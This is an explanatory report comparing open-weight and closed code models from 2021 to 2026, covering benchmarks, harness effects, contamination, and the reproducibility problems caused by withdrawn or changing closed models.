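# Are open-weight code models catching up with closed ones? The gap from 2021 to 2026, and what it means for reproducibility and technological sovereignty

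## Open-weight models, code benchmarks and two ways to state a gap

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Closed models run on their makers' computers, and customers can use them only through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Both kinds can write software, an ability that OpenAI's Codex made widely known in 2021. By 2026 the best models could take a bug report, find the fault in a large body of code and repair it without help. The quality of open-weight models matters to researchers who want to rerun an experiment on the same model years later, and to governments that would rather not depend on a few suppliers for a tool their programmers use every day.

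Test scores partly show whether open-weight models are catching up, but they also depend on the test and on the software around the model. Even when both stay fixed, the gap in points can shrink while the gap in time grows, or the reverse.

### What having the weights allows

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights using a huge quantity of text and code until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. The trained weights then determine how the model responds to any input.

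A developer can keep that file private or publish it. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, publication lets people run the model on their own or rented machines without sending data to its maker, which is useful to a hospital or a bank. They can also adapt it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own programs. This costs far less than training a model from nothing. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, saves memory but somewhat reduces quality. The maker can delete the official download but cannot recall the copies already circulating. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

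Users who download an open-weight model can keep using the same weights, whereas the maker of a closed model can change or withdraw it. The developer's loss of control is also a drawback, because anyone can fine-tune the safeguards out of a published model and the developer cannot see who does.

People can use open-weight models without owning the hardware. Inference providers run the models and sell access, much as a closed model's maker does, but a dissatisfied customer can look for another company that runs the same weights. A model counts as open-weight if others can download and run it, even if its licence limits what they can do with it or, as with the largest models, it needs expensive machines.

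An open-weight release can leave out a lot, most importantly the training data. A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models this way. It released Olmo 3 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, along with the whole training set of 5.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read (Ai2, 2025). Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that researchers need the data and code to reproduce results and to check a developer's assurances. Ai2 has an interest in arguing this, but a concrete example supports it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for disguised copies of test questions. Nobody outside the developer could run that search on a model whose training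 data is secret, even if its weights are public.

### From one function to eight hours in a terminal

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The simplest code benchmarks ask for a single function, a short piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of this kind, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. Unit tests are small programs that check the function by running it on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. The model's score is the share of problems it solves. HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, works the same way.

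Programmers spend much of their time working on existing code, and repository-repair benchmarks imitate this. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The research institute Epoch AI runs the test itself and describes the procedure in its *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives the whole code repository and a description of a problem, and has to find and change the relevant files. Unit tests then check the altered code. Most of the repairs are small. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, sorts the tasks by how long a person would need, and 455 of the 500 would take less than an hour.

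SWE-Bench Pro tasks require longer work. Solutions often span several files, and a change must pass new tests without breaking what worked before. The 731 public tasks cover Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Unit tests at this scale are unreliable unless someone checks them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480. In one of them, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", so their correct work failed.

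The hardest tests give the model a terminal, the text window in which a programmer types commands, and let it work on its own. The main example is Terminal-Bench. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes four parts to each of its tasks: a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution. The tasks include compiling code, training models and repairing broken environments. Version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* dates to August 2026, allows eight hours for every task. Since version 3.0 the tasks have also involved material such as music scores and engineering drawings, so results reflect long computer work in general as well as programming.

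Contamination and saturation can spoil any of these tests. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes the benchmark's tasks or their answers. It is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum, so its scores no longer distinguish them.

Contamination is easy to underestimate because a copy need not be word for word. For every MBPP problem, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one passage in Olmo 3's training data that posed or solved the same task in different words. The standard filters, all applied together, removed under 1% of the MBPP copies. Repair benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it abandoned the test as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are never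 published, remove the most direct route for contamination, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions.

Code benchmarks saturate quickly. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic, solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired version.

### The same model in two harnesses

A model asked for one function can write it out directly. To repair a repository or work in a terminal, it needs software that lets it act, called a harness. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to search the files for a word. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. A model working in such a loop is called a coding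 agent.

Harnesses differ in the instructions and tools they give the model, and in how they handle a conversation that outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, a command line, and never trims the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, send much longer instructions, and compress the history as it grows.

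These choices can change what a model gets done. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) ran one model on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks when it saw the full history, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when work stalled. A window that small is an extreme case because it fills almost at once (Dan and colleagues gave their open-weight models a million tokens). But gaps also appear between commercial harnesses under ordinary conditions. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex harness, which shares its name with the 2021 model. A more elaborate harness does not always score higher, and it can use far more tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0 where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.8%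 in one harness and 52.1% in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

Some of that difference is luck, because models vary their output and the same agent scores differently from run to run. To compare harness effects with this variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and reran unchanged combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best across the models, but some pairings showed real effects, in opposite directions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, where it failed to resume replies that had hit a length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

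Sources therefore disagree about how much the harness matters. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI judged that the harness affects the score as much as the model's ability does. The October 2026 measurements suggest a smaller effect for strong models with room to work. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each, and the gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model.

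Comparisons of open and closed models have this problem because the two often run in different harnesses. In the main results of Dan and colleagues, most of the Claude and GPT models run in harnesses their own makers built, while the open-weight models run in mini-SWE-agent. A lead of two or three points in such a table is weak evidence that one model is better, but a lead of thirty points is much stronger evidence.

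### Score gap and lag

Even if the scores are sound, there are two natural ways to measure the distance between open and closed models. The score gap is the difference in benchmark score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score.

An invented example shows how the score gap can stay the same while the time lag grows. Closed models score 60 on 1 January, 70 on 1 April and 80 on 1 July. On 1 August an open-weight model scores 70. The best closed model scores 80, so the score gap is 10 points. A closed model first reached 70 on 1 April, so the lag is 122 days. If nobody releases a model in the next month, the score gap on 1 September is still 10 points, but the lag is 153 days.

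The gap between open-weight and closed code models has not changed in benchmark points, but it is widening in days. The score gap changes only when someone releases a better model, while the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The score gap and the lag can also move in opposite directions. If, in the same invented example, a closed model scores 95 and an open-weight model 80 on 1 October, the score gap has widened to 15 points, but the lag has shrunk to 92 days, since a closed model first reached 80 on 1 July.

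| Date (invented) | Best closed | Best open-weight | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 80 | 70 | 10 points | 122 days |
| 1 September | 80 | 70 | 10 points | 153 days |
| 1 October | 95 | 80 | 15 points | 92 days |

Closed models gained 15 points between July and October, compared with 10 in each of the previous two quarters, so a shorter delay now means a larger gap in points. The 15 points matter for choosing a model in October, and the 92 days for judging how long a new ability stays exclusive to closed models.

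The lag can also jump with a small change in score. If the open-weight model of 1 August had scored 71 instead of 70, the first closed model to match it would have been the one of 1 July, and the lag would have been 31 days instead of 122. Serious estimates reduce these jumps by averaging over many models or many score levels, and their methods differ.

They also differ over the date at which the measurement ends. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time from when a closed model first scored as high as the open model to the open model's release. By that rule the invented model is 122 days behind on 1 August and on every later date. In June 2026 the formula put the open-weight GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model 60 on the scale used, which is a general index of ability, not a code test.

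Epoch AI gives its estimate in both months and points, again on a general index and not on code alone. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch compares those 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so points do not convert into months at a fixed rate.

A point also doesn't mean the same thing on every test. On the full SWE-Bench Pro V2, which is close to saturated, the open-weight Kimi K3 solves 97.5% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, a gap of 1.9 points. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues picked out as hardest, the same models score 88.2% and 98.0%, a gap of 9.8 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers saw the same widening between two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on the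 harder version 3.0. When an open-weight model leads, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, the score gap is negative and there is no lag to measure.

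## 2021 to 2023: Codex and the first open code models

The claim that open models are catching up on code dates from 2021 to 2023. Even then, it depended on which test people chose and whose figure for the closed model they used. Far stronger models have since replaced all the models of those years, and the test their developers used to compare them no longer separates good models from bad.

### Codex and HumanEval

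*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a family of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, its general language model, on Python code. OpenAI collected code from 54 million public GitHub repositories and kept 159 GB after filtering. The largest Codex model in the paper had 12 billion weights. Its descendants powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, and OpenAI offered others through its API until it withdrew them in 2023.

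To measure Codex, OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem contains the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest of the function, which is then checked with an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already contained solutions to many published ones. It ran the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution because two correct programs can look very different.

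Papers usually report HumanEval results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over the problems. Because answers vary, Chen and colleagues drew 200 for each problem and counted the correct ones. If 34 of the 200 pass, pass@1 for that problem is 34/200, or 17%. The more general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With n answers, of which c are correct, it is

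$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong, and with k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n. Extra attempts help most on hard problems. If one answer in 200 is right, pass@1 is 0.5%, but pass@100 is 50%, because a random half of the answers has an even chance of containing the right one.

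On HumanEval, the 12-billion-weight Codex scored 28.8% at pass@1 and 72.3% at pass@100, while GPT-3 scored 0%. The best open-weight model in the comparison, GPT-J from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, scored 11.6% at pass@1, about the same as a Codex model with a twentieth as many weights. The first gap between open and closed models on HumanEval was therefore 17.2 points. Codex's developers still expected a strong student who had finished an introductory programming course to solve more of the problems than Codex did.

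Further training on short, self-contained functions like those in the test raised Codex's score to 37.7%. Much of the progress over the next two years came from the same kind of training.

### Four open replies

In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) at the software company Salesforce set out to give researchers a model that they could download and that could compete with Codex, since none was available. They trained their models first on The Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, then on code in six languages, and finally on Python alone. The largest model, with 16.1 billion weights, scored 14.2% after the first stage, 18.3% after the second and 29.3% after the third, which matched the published Codex model. But by then OpenAI had a newer version, code-davinci-002, which scored 47.0%, leaving a gap of 17.7 points, almost exactly the same as with GPT-J.

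The pattern was similar on more practical questions. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of 945 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, about half of which need a code library. On the English questions, a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion weights scored 34.5%, ahead of the 12-billion-weight Codex at 31.9% but well behind code-davinci-002 at 47.2%.

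Salesforce published CodeGen's weights but not the Python data from the last stage. The BigCode project, led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, started with the data instead. It released *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 3.1 TB of source code in 30 programming languages, all under permissive licences, which let others reuse code with few conditions. Developers could search the collection for their own work and ask BigCode to remove it. The team trained small models on the collection and found that permissively licensed code alone was enough to match earlier published scores.

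BigCode released its own model, StarCoder, in May 2023. It trained the model on a trillion tokens from an enlarged version of The Stack, then on another 35 billion tokens of Python (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, *StarCoder*, 2023). StarCoder was the only one of the four open models whose main training data anyone could download. It scored 33.6% on HumanEval, about the same as Copilot's first model, code-cushman-001, which scored 33.5%. GPT-4, released two months earlier, scored 67.0%.

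The StarCoder paper describes HumanEval problems as simple puzzles, unlike the code that most programmers write, and also reports results on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science tasks. CodeGen was four points behind code-cushman-001 on HumanEval, but on DS-1000 it scored 11.7% against 18.1%. StarCoder led on DS-1000 with 26.0%, a clearer win over the older closed model than on HumanEval.

In August 2023, Meta released Code Llama in versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights, and it added one with 70 billion months later. Meta had trained its general model, Llama 2, on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code (Rozière, Gehring et al., 2023). The 34-billion version specialised for Python scored 53.7% on HumanEval, above the 48.1% that OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. Code Llama's licence allowed commercial use, which Meta had banned for its first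 LLaMA models. Meta did not release a variant trained on machine-written instructions, which scored 62.2%.

*WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University, reached higher scores with very little additional training. The team started with about 20,000 programming exercises and had GPT-3.5 make them harder over several rounds, for example by adding a constraint or including faulty code as a distraction. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. The team then fine-tuned two open-weight models on the resulting set of about 78,000 examples for just 200 steps. StarCoder's score rose from 33.6% to 57.3%, and the score of Code Llama's Python version rose from 53.7% to 71.5%.

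| Model | Date | Weights | Training data | Licence | HumanEval, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (closed) | July 2021 | 12 billion | Python from GitHub, unpublished | None, service only | 28.8% |
| CodeGen (Python) | March 2022 | 16.1 billion | The Pile, code in six languages, unpublished Python set | "Open source", in its makers' words | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | November 2022 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None, service only | 48.1% |
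| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None, service only | 67.0% |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 15.5 billion | The Stack, published | OpenRAIL-M: free use, with a list of forbidden purposes | 33.6% |
| WizardCoder 15B | June 2023 | 15.5 billion | StarCoder's, plus 78,000 examples from GPT-3.5 | Follows StarCoder | 57.3% |
| Code Llama (Python) | August 2023 | 34 billion | Llama 2's, plus 600 billion tokens, mostly code, unpublished | Llama 2 licence: research and commercial use | 53.7% |
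| WizardCoder 34B | August 2023 | 34 billion | Code Llama's, plus the same 78,000 examples | Follows Code Llama | 71.5% |
| Code Llama (Instruct) | January 2024 | 70 billion | Llama 2's, plus over a trillion tokens, mostly code, unpublished | Llama 2 licence | 67.8% |

By these figures, an open-weight model had overtaken GPT-4 at writing short functions by August 2023, five months after GPT-4's release. The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because each score comes from the paper that introduced the model. The papers also measured pass@1 slightly differently. Rozière and colleagues scored only the model's most likely answer to each problem, while the others averaged over many varied answers.

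### What "quickly catching up" rested on

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary*, surveyed the tasks on which open models had matched it. They wrote that "the gap is getting narrower and narrower" and that open models were quickly catching up. Much of their evidence came from general tests of conversation and knowledge. For code they relied mainly on HumanEval, where four open models stood above GPT-3.5: Phi-1 with 50.6%, WizardCoder 15B with 57.3%, Lemur-70B-chat with 61.0% and OpenChat-3.5 with 77.4%. (They gave WizardCoder's lead as 19.1% in absolute terms. It was 9.2 points, which is 19.1% of GPT-3.5's score.)

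All four comparisons used 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the figure from OpenAI's own report. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT scored 73.2% on HumanEval when taking its most likely answer, and 69.4% when averaging over varied answers. Against either number, only OpenChat-3.5 keeps its lead. OpenAI's figure may well have been right for the version it tested, but OpenAI went on updating the model while the open-model papers kept using the old figure.

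GPT-4's HumanEval score also differs between papers. OpenAI reported 67.0%, while Liu and colleagues measured 88.4%. WizardCoder 34B is 4.5 points ahead of GPT-4 in the table published by its makers, Luo and colleagues, but 15.2 points behind in Liu and colleagues' table. When WizardCoder's answers were allowed to vary, Liu and colleagues measured 61.6%, about ten points less than Luo and colleagues had reported for the same procedure. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collected other cases where papers disagreed about one model's HumanEval score. A ten-point difference between HumanEval scores from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

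### More tests, lower scores

Liu and colleagues checked whether HumanEval's tests caught wrong code and found that they often didn't. In one problem, the function must return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them correctly and then converted the result into a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. It passed every original test but failed a new one with the numbers 6, 8 and 1.

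Their tool, EvalPlus, finds such errors by running more tests. ChatGPT reads a correct solution and writes about 30 test inputs for it. A program then repeatedly alters these inputs, for example by adding one to a number or deleting an item from a list, to produce about a thousand more. Finally, the tool runs the model's function and the correct solution on all of them and compares the outputs. This raised the average from 9.6 tests per problem (by their count) to 764.1. The team also had to rewrite HumanEval's own solutions, because 18 of the 164 were faulty, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

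They called the stricter test HumanEval+ and ran 26 models on it. These are the scores for a single most likely answer to each problem:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT (closed) | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Code Llama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% |

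Every model's score fell, but the results still largely supported the claim that open-weight models were catching up. Two fine-tuned versions of Code Llama, WizardCoder and Phind, moved ahead of ChatGPT, and GPT-4's lead over the best open-weight model shrank from 15.2 points to 9.1. The leads over ChatGPT were small, at 1.2 points for WizardCoder and 3.7 for Phind, or two and six of the 164 problems.

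### Learning from ChatGPT's answers

WizardCoder's success also raised the question of how far one model can get by training on another's outputs, which AI developers call distillation. Many people in 2023 thought distillation would soon erase the advantage of closed models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned three models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights, on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and other public collections of its answers, using between 0.3 and 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

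The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in automatic tests (HumanEval and two tests of general knowledge), more imitation data improved scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them, whereas starting from a larger model raised them. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA answered with a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% expected from a second answer by ChatGPT itself. For code, the study's only evidence is the HumanEval result, because the team removed programming prompts from the human comparison on the ground that the raters could not judge them reliably.

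The same study found that imitating ChatGPT on a single type of task improved a model's performance on that task. On one type of factual question, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training, 15% after training on a broad mix of conversations, and 27% after training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples of that question type. ChatGPT scored 31%.

WizardCoder mostly fits this finding. It was fine-tuned only on programming exercises, starting from base models that had already been trained on a great deal of code. StarCoder solved a third of HumanEval before the fine-tuning, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight LLaMA models that the Berkeley team used solved 10.5% and 15.8%, according to the StarCoder paper. Gudibande and colleagues thought that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. On that view, WizardCoder's ability came largely from the code that BigCode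 and Meta had trained on, not from the 78,000 exercises. The gain did carry over to other tests, since WizardCoder also beat the other open models on DS-1000 and on versions of HumanEval in eight other programming languages.

### HumanEval after 2023

At the end of 2023, the evidence suggested that open-weight models wrote short Python functions about as well as ChatGPT, that GPT-4 was still clearly ahead, and that imitation could polish a model but not close the remaining gap. The first two conclusions hold up, but the third was too pessimistic, because developers later used distillation on a much larger scale to pass on real ability. The Berkeley team had allowed for this possibility, as they expected imitation to need either enormous amounts of data or a better starting model.

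HumanEval scores are no longer trusted. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (March 2024) searched The Pile and The Stack, on which CodeGen and StarCoder had trained, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems. It found solutions to a significant portion of the problems, and models did much better on those than on the rest, regardless of difficulty. Recall therefore probably accounts for part of the 2022 and 2023 scores, though how much is hard to say. GPT-4 may have gained from recall too, but its training data is secret.

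A few months later, researchers at the AI company Cohere described two less obvious kinds of leakage in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024). Test problems can enter a model through training examples written by another model. WizardCoder was trained on exercises written this way, though Luo and colleagues took precautions against leakage. Developers can also keep whichever version of a model scores best on the test, which fits the model to the test without training on it.

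By November 2026 there was clear evidence that some open-weight models had memorized HumanEval. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four of them by giving each a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then letting it keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems in the test, in order, and even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. Across all runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions, compared with 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7% when the researchers marked every reproduced problem as wrong.

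## Reproducibility: from the withdrawal of Codex in 2023 to local running in 2026

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of its Codex API that it would close the service that Thursday. Researchers had been building on Codex for over a year. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in two Princeton researchers' newsletter, AI Snake Oil, counted 96 preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts since August 2021. The true number of papers using Codex was probably higher, because the count left out papers published elsewhere and unfinished papers.

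The protest was mainly about the three days' notice. Software companies usually give months or years of warning before they withdraw a product. Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, thought the short notice was shaking people's confidence in OpenAI as a platform, even though Codex had been free during its long trial period. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which did worse than Codex in some settings.

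OpenAI partly relented. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, it replied on Twitter that it hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. They had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time". That access had ended by the time Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to rerun a study that relied mostly on code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model.

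Closed labs still retire models, though OpenAI now keeps some versions for longer. In 2023 it sold dated snapshots, which were fixed versions of a model that customers could request by name, and maintained each one for three months. Angermeir and colleagues could still use a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 more than a year after its release, but text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model in the studies they checked, was no longer available. OpenAI promises that nothing it does will change a snapshot's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how far this promise holds.

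### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

A closed model can also change while customers are using it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several kinds of task. To test coding, they used the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, so the models were unlikely to have trained on them. Each prompt asked for only code, and the researchers submitted the model's whole reply to LeetCode's automatic judge, which runs the code on tests.

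The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June, while the share for GPT-3.5 fell from 22% to 2%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They distinguished a model's capability, which comes from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which its maker adjusts often and cheaply by fine-tuning. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put three backquotes before and after its code so that a chat window would display it neatly, and the judge can't run a reply that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test therefore penalised formatting and never measured whether the code was correct.

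They were right about the cause but not quite right about the measure. As a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil (2023) pointed out, the judge accepted a reply only if the code also passed its tests. The revised paper settles the matter by giving scores with the extra text removed:

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply sent to the judge | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
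| Extra text removed first | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

With the marks removed, GPT-4 solved 26 problems in March and 35 in June. The test is small, but it suggests that GPT-4 had, if anything, improved at programming.

Another of the study's results, on telling prime numbers from composite ones, is harder to dismiss. The first version of the paper tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model labelled almost everything prime and the June model almost everything composite, so neither did better than guessing. But when Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composites, the March model still scored 84.0% and the June model 51.1%. This is probably because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew composites at random, and many of those are even or divisible by 5. The March model wrote out its steps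 and caught these easy cases, while the June model, also asked to think step by step, mostly answered in one word.

So the service had changed, but the claim that it had declined in general did not hold up. James Zou, a co-author of the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. For someone trying to repeat a study, the direction of the change hardly matters. A researcher who scored raw replies would have published 52% in March and 10% in June for what looked like the same model.

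Both versions in this comparison had dated names, so a researcher could have requested the March one until OpenAI withdrew it. The risk is greater with a general name, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5, run twice under one such name, two months apart, in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. That test did not involve code, and none of the drift studies that paper reviews states how small a change it could have detected. The 2023 paper does provide a baseline for its opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, whereas asking the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March model and 7.0% for the June one.

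### Rerunning, repeating and rebuilding

People use "reproducible" for three different activities. Rerunning a study means using the same model and procedure to check whether the published result recurs. Repeating the study with a new model shows whether the finding holds beyond the original model. Rebuilding means training the model again from its data and code, which lets researchers investigate where an ability came from.

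When a model is withdrawn, studies that used it can't be rerun, and repeating them on another model gives results that are hard to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, used code-davinci-002 to test a method that adds automatically extracted facts about a program to the prompt, so that the model writes a better summary of the code. Their method beat the baseline, a prompt with similar examples. Angermeir and colleagues could test it only on gpt-3.5-turbo, in a version that may have been newer than the original one. The method was still slightly ahead of the baseline for Java but behind it for Python and PHP. Perhaps the newer model needs different prompts, or perhaps the original result was a fluke. Anyone who had the old model could rerun the study to find out.

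Downloaded weights let researchers rerun old experiments. For instance, a researcher who has kept a copy of Salesforce's CodeGen, from 2022, can still run that year's prompts on it. But nobody outside Salesforce can rebuild the model, because the company did not release all of the training data.

Rebuilding needs a fully open model, such as Ai2's Olmo or StarCoder2, the 2024 successor to BigCode's StarCoder. The search of Olmo 3's training data for disguised test questions, described above, needed the data but no new training. A rebuild could go further by removing those passages, retraining the model and measuring how far its score falls. Because training involves chance, the new model would be similar but not identical. Few university groups could afford to retrain a model the size of today's best, so in practice this method is limited to small models. Most studies of code models don't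 investigate the training data, and for them the weights are enough.

Some researchers conclude that science should avoid closed models altogether. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls them generally ill-suited to scientific purposes, with some notable exceptions. In an April 2023 essay, the computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed the milder rule that reviewers should not be able to demand a comparison with a model that is neither open nor reasonably reproducible. A complete ban would prevent researchers from studying how programmers work with closed tools, which many of them use. It would also have kept the strongest models of most years out of the literature.

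### How many studies anyone could rerun

To learn how bad the problem was in practice, Angermeir and colleagues collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from the 2024 editions of ICSE and ASE, two leading software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 had published code and data that seemed complete, and the code ran for only five of those 18.

They then ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until the bill reached $500, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own results. No paper passed completely, two passed in part, and three failed. In one of the partial passes, a paper on a tool for sorting programs' log messages, 25 of 32 published values fell inside the range. One of the failures missed by a wide margin. GPT-4 had reportedly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other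 languages correctly, but the reruns gave between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so the cause remains unknown.

Most of these failures had causes other than closed models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to repair. Eight did not name the model. Among the 18 that looked complete, missing files affected six and conflicts between software library versions affected six, with some overlap. Retired models affected five, and open weights would have removed only this last obstacle. The audit covered only papers that used an OpenAI model, so it can't show whether studies of open-weight models are easier to reproduce.

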